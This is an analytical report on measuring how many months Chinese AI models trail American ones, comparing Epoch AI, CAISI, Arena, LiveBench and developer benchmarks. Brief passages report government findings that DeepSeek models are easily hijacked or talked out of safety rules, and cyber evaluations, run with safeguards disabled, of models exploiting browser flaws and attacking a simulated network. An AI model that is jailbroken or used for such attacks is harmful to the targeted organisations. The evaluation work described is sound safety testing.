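Amodei's essay defended export controls using a simple account of training costs. Spending more on training gives a better model. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Meanwhile, better methods and chips lower the cost of reaching any given level, by his guess about fourfold a year. Every frontier company regularly finds such savings, so a cheaper model of last year's quality is to be expected.

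He argued that V3's low cost was one of these expected savings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was up to a year old, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much to train. V3 was also worse than Sonnet, which he estimated was worth another factor of two in training cost, a figure he called generous to DeepSeek. A model of V3's quality should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

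His arithmetic roughly holds up. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, so V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than that, and "a few $10M's" suggests a number near or below it. Epoch AI also estimates that the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about eight times as much training compute as V3, 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations against 3.4 × 10²⁴, although it labels the Claude figure speculative. The weak point is the factor of two for V3 being worse than Sonnet, which was a competitor's judgement. If V3 was really as good as Sonnet, the trend predicted a saving of three or four times, and DeepSeek did considerably better than that. Still, DeepSeek's own software engineering results give the factor some support.

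Amodei praised V3's engineering and was much less impressed by R1. He argued that the new reinforcement learning stage was so young that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so for a while any company with a strong base model could build a good reasoner. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only about a sixth more training compute than V3, which fits his account. Amodei called the moment a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies began to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, and then billions, on that stage. If he was right, R1's short lag was partly due to good timing.

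He did think it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected fall in cost. At the Council on Foreign Relations he said that until recently only three to five companies, all American, could build frontier models, and that DeepSeek's arrival among them worried him.

### Whether the export controls had failed

Amodei argued that chip restrictions still mattered, though many people concluded they were pointless if a Chinese company could build such models with restricted chips. He said companies don't buy fewer chips when training gets cheaper, because a smarter model is worth so much that they spend the savings on building one. He told the Council that costs were falling fourfold a year while spending was rising about tenfold. Each gain in efficiency also makes a billion dollars' worth of chips more powerful, so it matters more whether a rival has them.

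He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China also had them, both countries would have such systems, and China might take the lead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China didn't have them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI. He said only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. As in his earlier writing, he did not say how many months the lead would be or propose using any of it for safety.

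On the same day, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued instead that the controls might be speeding China up, because a shortage of chips had pushed its engineers to use them more efficiently, while American chip companies lost sales.

V3 offers some evidence for this. DeepSeek put much work into moving data between chips, which the export rules had made slower on the H800. But the technique of using only part of a model at a time is older than the controls, as is the incentive to save money, and American companies with far more chips looked for the same savings. DeepSeek's two models also don't show that the shortage helped overall, which depends on what the same engineers could have built with more and better chips.

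Amodei replied that DeepSeek had never been very short of chips, so shortage could not explain its success. This is hard to reconcile with his other claim, that the controls were working. He supported that claim by pointing to DeepSeek's reported mix of chips: H800s probably shipped before the 2023 ban, less capable H20s that were still legal, and some H100s that must have been smuggled. Without the controls, he argued, DeepSeek would have had only top chips. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied fully with the rules. At the Council, Amodei said that DeepSeek's chips were "roughly on par" with those of American companies, and a little later that it had a relatively small amount of compute.

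The two claims are compatible if the controls are meant to constrain China only at a larger scale. Amodei said he had never thought they could stop China getting a few tens of thousands of chips, since a country can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. On that view, DeepSeek's success did not test the policy, though it does count against the expectation that the controls would keep Chinese models well behind in 2025. Nothing in early 2025 could confirm Amodei's argument either, because it was about clusters that did not yet exist.

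A lead based on chips is also vulnerable to theft, as Aschenbrenner had worried. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that if systems smarter than almost all humans appeared in 2026 or 2027, China could by default steal the first of them almost at once. The commenter allowed that, read charitably, Amodei might still be right, because China would probably not have enough chips to run the stolen systems on a competitive scale.

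## The gap measured in months: Epoch AI and CAISI, 2025 to May 2026

The gap stopped shrinking after R1. On Epoch AI's index, R1 was about four months behind the American frontier when it came out in January 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was seven and a half months behind in December. In spring 2026, Epoch AI and CAISI each found that DeepSeek's next flagship, V4 Pro, was roughly as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier.

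Epoch AI and CAISI each place every model on a single capability scale before measuring the gap in months. Published estimates differ mostly because they use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

### How Epoch AI scores models

No single test can cover several years of progress. GPT-4 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough to separate the best models of 2026, and those models get almost everything right on the tests that once challenged GPT-4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, describes how Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using models that took several tests to link one test to another. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

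For a model with capability *C* taking a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α*, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 25 per cent to 72. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement should raise the score only from 39 per cent to 59.

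A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Its inputs do not include a model's release date, developer or compute, so the method does not assume that newer or American models are better. For convenience, Epoch AI scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

The results are imprecise. V3.2 scored 146.5, but Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval runs from 144.8 to 147.7, a range equal to about two and a half months of progress at the American frontier. Scores also change between editions, because Epoch AI re-estimates them all when new results come in. In the edition used for its US-China comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was 1.7 points behind OpenAI's o3, and Epoch AI noted that no Chinese model had yet passed o3. In the September 2026 edition, Kimi K2 Thinking is less than a point behind, which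 Epoch AI's rule treats as level.

Developers can also distort the index by publishing only their best results. Epoch AI counters this by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, according to its *FAQ*. It cannot fully correct for developers who optimise their models for well-known benchmarks, and accepts that it may overrate some models as a result.

How many months a point represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI found that the frontier had climbed 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year before that. A point therefore represented two months of progress in the earlier period and represents less than one now. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 was three points behind the best American model, yet Epoch AI counted it as having taken 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, because the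 frontier had barely moved for a year after GPT-4 came out. V3.2 was 6.6 points behind on its release in December 2025, which amounted to less than eight months. Between those dates, China's gap widened in points but nearly halved in months.

### The main Chinese releases of 2025

Epoch AI's average gap of seven months, with a range of four to 14, covers every day up to the end of 2025, including the days between Chinese releases.

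The table lists the main models that DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot (which makes Kimi) released in 2025, with their scores in the September 2026 edition. "Months behind match" counts from the release of the newest American frontier model that the Chinese model equalled or beat, treating scores within one point as equal. "Months since passed" counts from the release of the first American model to score more than a point higher than the Chinese one.

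| Release in 2025 | Model | ECI | Newest American frontier model matched | Months behind match | Months since passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 29 April | Qwen3 | 139.6 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| 28 May | DeepSeek-R1, updated | 142.0 | o1, December 2024 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 12 July | Kimi K2 | 140.6 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
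| 25 July | Qwen3 Thinking | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 24 September | Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 29 September | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 145.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 6 November | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 December | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The higher figures, counted from the matched model, are comparable with Epoch AI's average of seven months because they fit its published minimum of four months. The last column sounds closer to Epoch AI's written rule, which is based on the last day on which the American frontier was no better, but it gives R1 a lag of only six or seven weeks.

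The April Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max were no better than the best earlier Chinese model, so they did not change the national gap. The other six models each set a new Chinese record. Their lags were between four and six months up to July, then rose with every release. From 25 July to 1 December, the Chinese record rose by 1.7 points and the American record by 5.6.

A new Chinese release can suddenly narrow the gap. Just before DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, the best Chinese model was 8.4 months behind the comparable American model, and the update cut that to 5.7 months. Epoch AI averages the gap over every day, which smooths out such jumps.

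### Why the open-weight gap is a different question

Epoch AI has also published smaller figures for the lag of open-weight models, which are easy to mistake for China's lag. In October 2025, it reported that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months. Its method note gives 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The four-month figure for 2026 covers 1 January to 28 May.

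These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, whatever country they come from. In summer 2024, Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. The open-weight gap was therefore zero until OpenAI released o1-mini that September, but Llama and Claude were both American, and the best Chinese model was still behind.

The comparison also leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which is available only through an API. Qwen3-Max counts when measuring China's best models, but not when measuring the best open-weight models. Someone worried about criminals using powerful AI needs to know how soon those capabilities become free to download, while a government considering a pause needs to know how good China's best model is, whether or not anyone else can run it.

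The two questions had nearly the same answer in early 2026 because the strongest open-weight models were by then Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1. But Epoch AI's figures of seven and four months cover different periods and different groups of models, and Epoch AI used different rules for deciding when a model had caught up, so the figures do not show that China almost halved its lag.

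### Why eight points came out as four months

The 2026 open-weight figures look inconsistent. Epoch AI reported a gap of four months, but the average score gap was eight points and the frontier was rising by 14 or 15 points a year, which implies a gap of six to seven months.

The difference comes mainly from its rule for deciding when a model has caught up. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark results at random, so that some appeared more than once and others dropped out, and refitted the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an earlier closed model if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these refits, even if the closed model led in the rest.

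Epoch AI did not use this allowance for the score gap, which is one best estimate minus the other. When it required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the time gap grew from four months to six, close to what the eight points imply. The remaining difference is probably because a new American release immediately widens the score gap but not the time gap.

The measured lag of Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, can depend heavily on the rule. K2.6 scored 151.6 in the edition that Epoch AI used, compared with 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, and 154.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December. Under the strict rule, K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag started on 18 November and was five months. If K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro in one refit out of 20, the lag would start on 11 December and be 4.3 months. If it also beat GPT-5.2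 Pro that often, the lag would start in February, when OpenAI released its next frontier model, and be 2.4 months.

Under the 5 per cent rule, noisier scores produce a shorter lag, because they make it easier for a weaker model to come out ahead in one refit out of 20. Six months is therefore the better figure to use as a best estimate, while four months is closer to the shortest lag that the data allow.

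Epoch AI thinks even its best estimate may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. Epoch suggests that the developers of these models may work harder at raising public scores. CAISI's evaluations provide some evidence on this, since they include tests whose questions developers have not seen.

### CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation and its later method

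CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It tested R1, the May update of R1, and V3.1, which DeepSeek released in August. For comparison, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on local machines from their published parameters rather than through DeepSeek's own service.

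The American models did better on almost all of the 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reported the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models cost more to use, were much easier to hijack or talk out of their safety rules, and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged.

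CAISI compared models at one moment and did not convert the difference into a length of time. Its comparison also left out V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek released the day before CAISI published. V3.2-Exp scored three ECI points higher than the updated R1, the best DeepSeek model CAISI had tested.

For its evaluation of V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI used a method that can give a lag in months. It borrowed from item response theory, a way of marking exams in which pupils answer questions of different difficulty. Epoch AI's index has the same origin. Each model has a capability *θ*, and each task has a difficulty *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is:

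*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model succeeds half the time on a task when its capability *θ* equals the task's difficulty *δ*. The odds of success are *e*^(*θ* − *δ*), so a given gain in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. A gain of about 1.1 in *θ* triples the odds, because *e*^1.1 is about 3. That gain is 200 points on CAISI's published scale.

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The American line was about eight months ahead.

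CAISI's method differs from Epoch AI's mainly in slopes and weights. CAISI's formula has no slope, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Epoch AI estimates from the data how informative each benchmark is, whereas CAISI chose the weights itself. It weighted five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and did the same for the benchmarks within each domain.

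### What CAISI found about DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, one day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and found it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, and includes Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, for comparison.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
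|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
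| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| All | Fitted score (points, not per cent) | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

V4 Pro's fitted score was 460 points below GPT-5.5's. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times V4 Pro's (3^(460/200)), or between about 10 and 16 times allowing for the margins of error on both scores. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time, and if V4 Pro solves it one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds were about three times as good.

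The percentages in the table make the gap look smaller than that. In the cyber tests, 71 per cent against 32 is only about five times the odds. The factor of 12.5 applies to a single task, and a benchmark also contains tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can solve. Suppose a third of the tasks were trivial for both models, a third were hopeless for both, and V4 Pro solved half of the rest. V4 Pro would score 50 per cent overall and GPT-5.5 only 64, even with 12.5 times the odds of solving each task in the remaining third.

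CAISI judged V4 Pro's performance similar to GPT-5's, and the eight-month gap is roughly the time between their releases. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the American frontier gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace, the odds of the best American model solving a given task tripled every 3.7 months.

The weights also affect the result. V4 Pro was well behind Opus 4.6 on only three benchmarks: the cyber test, the abstract reasoning test and PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, so its only cyber test and its only abstract reasoning test each counted as much as all three mathematics tests together, where V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6. V4 Pro is about five points behind in a plain average of the nine percentages and nearly eight points behind in an average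 by domain. Someone who cares most about dangerous capabilities might want to give cyber even more weight, and someone who wants a mathematics assistant would give it less.

### DeepSeek's own estimate

V4 Pro looked much closer to the frontier in DeepSeek's own tests. CAISI concluded from DeepSeek's results that the model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released about two months earlier. CAISI found the model clearly weaker on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported.

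DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, as every developer does. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also includes comparisons that favour a Chinese developer. For example, V4 Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 350 of 527 comparisons of reports written in Chinese.

Choosing favourable tests and training too closely on public benchmarks could both explain this, and CAISI's results fit either explanation. On the five best-known public tests in its table, which cover software engineering, graduate-level science and mathematics, V4 Pro was within five percentage points of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. On those results alone, CAISI too would have put V4 Pro about level with a model less than three months old. V4 Pro fell well behind on three other tests, including the two that CAISI described as held out and uncontaminated, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set.

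That would be expected if V4 Pro had learned the public tests too well. But PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 also require different skills from exam questions, and V4 Pro may simply be weaker at long programming jobs and unfamiliar puzzles. It was also far behind on the cyber benchmark, which uses challenges from a university's training platform and was not one of the two held-out tests. Comparing public and private versions of the same test would show which explanation matters more.

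DeepSeek claimed less for V4 Pro than its benchmark tables suggested. In a passage of the report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company wrote that the model outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It concluded that its development "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months".

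The release dates roughly fit that range. The two models V4 Pro beat were four to five months old, and the two it fell short of were about two months old. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* called such candour unusual in a model release.

Outside analysts thought the gap was at the long end of DeepSeek's range or beyond it. *DeepSeek V4*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported DeepSeek's admission and added that the gap "feels further". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found the admission broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead, and said the lead might be growing.

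DeepSeek's upper figure of six months is fairly close to CAISI's eight, given that developers release frontier models only every month or two. The two-month figure is the outlier, and it depends on DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek did not claim it.

### Objections to CAISI's estimate

CAISI built PortBench itself and has kept it private, though it has promised to publish a detailed description later. Outsiders therefore cannot check the results, and DeepSeek cannot find out which tasks its model failed or argue that some were unfair.

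CAISI's best answer is that a test stops being a fair measure once developers can train on it. It also said that it chose its benchmarks in advance, not by their results. This addresses the worry that it dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well, though outsiders have to take its word for it. Choosing in advance does not settle whether the five domains and equal weights were the right choice.

A Chinese model might also do badly because the testers ran it badly. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, so a basic mistake is unlikely. But V4 Pro's largest shortfalls included PortBench and the cyber test, in which a model has to use tools over many steps, and those results depend more on the software around the model than GPQA-Diamond results do. CAISI gave every model the same software and the same limits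 on how much text it could process. It acknowledged that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' for reasons like these. A shared setup could handicap any model designed for a different one, including American models.

CAISI is also part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in the result. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) reported that the 2025 evaluation described Chinese models as "adversary AI", and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A government that wants companies and allies to avoid Chinese models benefits from a finding that those models are far behind. But officials asking for more money or tighter export controls would benefit from a narrow gap, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

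CAISI has also published results favourable to DeepSeek. In 2025, it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than American ones, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model it considered comparable in both ability and price. Across the seven benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

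The strongest support for CAISI's result comes from Epoch AI, a private organisation that relies much more on public tests. On Epoch AI's index, V4 Pro scored 149.2 and GPT-5 scored 150. The two findings are not completely independent, since both organisations use item response theory and include ARC puzzles, but government bias in CAISI's choice of tests would not have affected Epoch AI's score.

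Epoch AI, however, scored two Chinese models released earlier in April above V4 Pro. GLM-5.1 scored 1.6 points higher and Kimi K2.6 1.8, although the margins of error overlap. K2.6 was 6.4 months behind the newest American frontier model it matched, compared with 8.5 months for V4 Pro. In May, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max matched Gemini 3 Pro six months after Google released it. CAISI's eight months may therefore be a fair estimate of DeepSeek's lag but overstate China's by about two months.

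## Measurements that disagree in 2026

In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that America's lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* raised the prospect of Chinese models falling up to nine months behind. American developers released several strong models in between, which explains part of the change. But analysts already disagreed in July, when their estimates of how far one new Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was behind ranged from one week to six months.

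### What Stanford and Bloomberg Intelligence compared

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, contains the best-known statement that China has caught up. It says the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", and puts it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 per cent of the Chinese model's rating.

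A percentage gap between chess-style ratings means very little, because only the difference in points affects who is expected to win. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 39-point lead means that Opus 4.6 should win about 56 per cent of its votes against the Chinese model. If Arena had started every model 1,000 points lower, voters would have made the same choices, but the gap would have been 8.4 per cent. Percentages also make large gaps look small. GPT-4 was 15.2 per cent ahead of the best open-weight model on Arena in May 2023, which means it should have won nearly three votes in four.

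Still, 56 per cent is a narrow margin. OpenAI's best model was 22 points behind Opus 4.6, more than half as far behind as ByteDance's, and few people would have called OpenAI a follower. Arena measures which answers people like, and a request for help with an email rarely shows which model could finish a week's programming. Stanford HAI also cited other researchers' warning that a high Arena rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site. Developers may be able to test several versions of a model there privately, and training on Arena-style conversations improves results on Arena-style tests.

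Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, used a different source, LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and other tasks. In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, a Bloomberg report, gave the next estimate, from 5 October, in which the analyst Robert Lea put the gap at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, had scored 81.1, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model.

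A percentage makes more sense here, since LiveBench scores its tasks out of 100. But Lea compared only the best model on each side, so a single release can change the result. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Lea warned that such rankings shift.

Neither organisation converted its percentage into months, but people quote the percentages beside estimates of time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, quoted the 3 per cent and 2.7 per cent figures alongside a remark by Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University. He said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and that the gap had since narrowed to "about two to three months". He did not explain how he arrived at either estimate. Two to three months is within the range for R1 at its release, but on Epoch AI's index the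 Chinese lag had grown to more than seven months by the end of 2025.

### How far behind was Kimi K3?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet, almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's seven-week-old Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's five-week-old Claude Fable 5 on 12. If one accepts Moonshot's selection of tests, K3 was slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

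Other early results were just as strong. K3 debuted at the top of Arena's coding leaderboard, the first Chinese model to do so. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*, judges comparing web pages and other visual coding work preferred K3's version about 76 per cent of the time, against roughly 58 per cent for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run a model quickly. Kernels help researchers run experiments faster, so K3 had no measurable lag on at least one skill that speeds up AI research.

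The table shows the lag in months on the day K3 came out, as measured by different methods. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a popular score that combines several benchmarks with fixed weights.

| Method | Kimi K3's lag in months |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's tests, counting from GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2 |
| Moonshot's tests, counting from Opus 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis, counting from the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
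| Artificial Analysis, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI score, counting from the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI score, trend lines | 6.1 |

On both indexes, comparing trend lines gives a longer lag than comparing the nearest models, because the trend lines average in earlier Chinese models that were further behind. The trend lines overstate the lag if K3 began a faster Chinese trend, while the nearest-model figures understate China's usual lag if K3 was one unusually good release. scaling01 saw no reason why K3's size alone should have broken the trend, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the Chinese trend line.

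thezvi judged K3 to be at least four months behind the best closed models and probably six. He thought that it was probably weaker in practical use than in benchmarks, partly because Moonshot ran the tests at maximum effort, which typically meant processing far more text than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did on similar tasks. None of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks measured that efficiency. A developer comparing two models for a safety plan might not mind, since a slow and expensive model can still be dangerous. But if a country has few chips, a model that needs more computing for each task will give it fewer working copies.

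### The cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in the summer of 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind at cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* named the models as Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and gave the lag for most of 2025 as six to ten months. Hacking skill is a poor guide to a model's other abilities, but NDTV presented the estimate as a measure of AI in general. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2 in July and found that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, while its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

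UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The main test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage between triggering the flaw and taking control of the program. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They gained full control in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 did so in none.

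The agencies also tested the models on a simulated company network, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between step 28 and step 29. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times out of ten. The network had no defenders and a deliberately planted route through it, so these are not the success rates to expect against a real company.

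These score gaps look like more than a few months, but CAISI's two assessments imply a surprisingly short lag. K3 beat GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.2 was about as good as an American model released in February. If both findings hold, K3 was at most five months or so behind in July. American models must then have improved very quickly after February to open such a large score gap in so little time. K3's forward-looking lag could still have been long, since Chinese developers would have had to match all of that improvement.

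Five months is a rough upper limit, because UK AISI and CAISI based K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone but rated the other models on a wider range of tasks. Neither gave a figure in months. They also turned off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The public versions have safeguards on, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an ordinary criminal, the practical American advantage was therefore smaller than the scores suggest, and may not have existed.

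### From a record low to talk of nine months

Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July. ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released better models. Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3 in August, and Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.3* (2026) described it as ahead of K3 on many benchmarks and ahead of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some. V4.1 Flash and Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent figure followed. The gap could seem to be closing or opening depending on whether one had just read about a Chinese release or an American one.

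By late November, American releases had widened the gap on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta between them. The gap was 28 per cent of the leader's score. Less than two months earlier, Lea's figure from LiveBench had been 3 per cent. The models could not plausibly have changed enough in that time to explain the difference, so most of it must come from the tests.

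Tom's Hardware also cited an Epoch AI report that put a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware does not explain the figure, but it is probably either GLM-5.3's lag behind the frontier or a difference in capability converted into time, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, after GLM-5.3 came out. Either way, it is not evidence that China was falling further behind, because Epoch AI's average gap for China since 2023 was already seven months, and its stricter estimate for open-weight models in early 2026 was six.

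The estimate of up to nine months is weaker still. Tom's Hardware began with an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. It then argued that the gap would grow to nine months if American measures against distillation slowed Chinese developers further. The article doesn't say who made the nine-month estimate or how it was calculated. Nine months is plausible, since CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May, but it is a conditional forecast that some readers will have mistaken for a measurement.

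### Choice of tests

Differences in what each index contains explain most of the disagreement over Kimi K3. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included 12 on images and 12 on agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Only three covered reasoning and general knowledge, and none tested long documents or advanced mathematics. Artificial Analysis gives 58 per cent of its index's weight to agentic work and short programming problems, so scaling01 considered it a good measure of "everyday usefulness" but a poor one of general ability. The ECI covers a wider range of tests and gives K3 a lag about three times as long.

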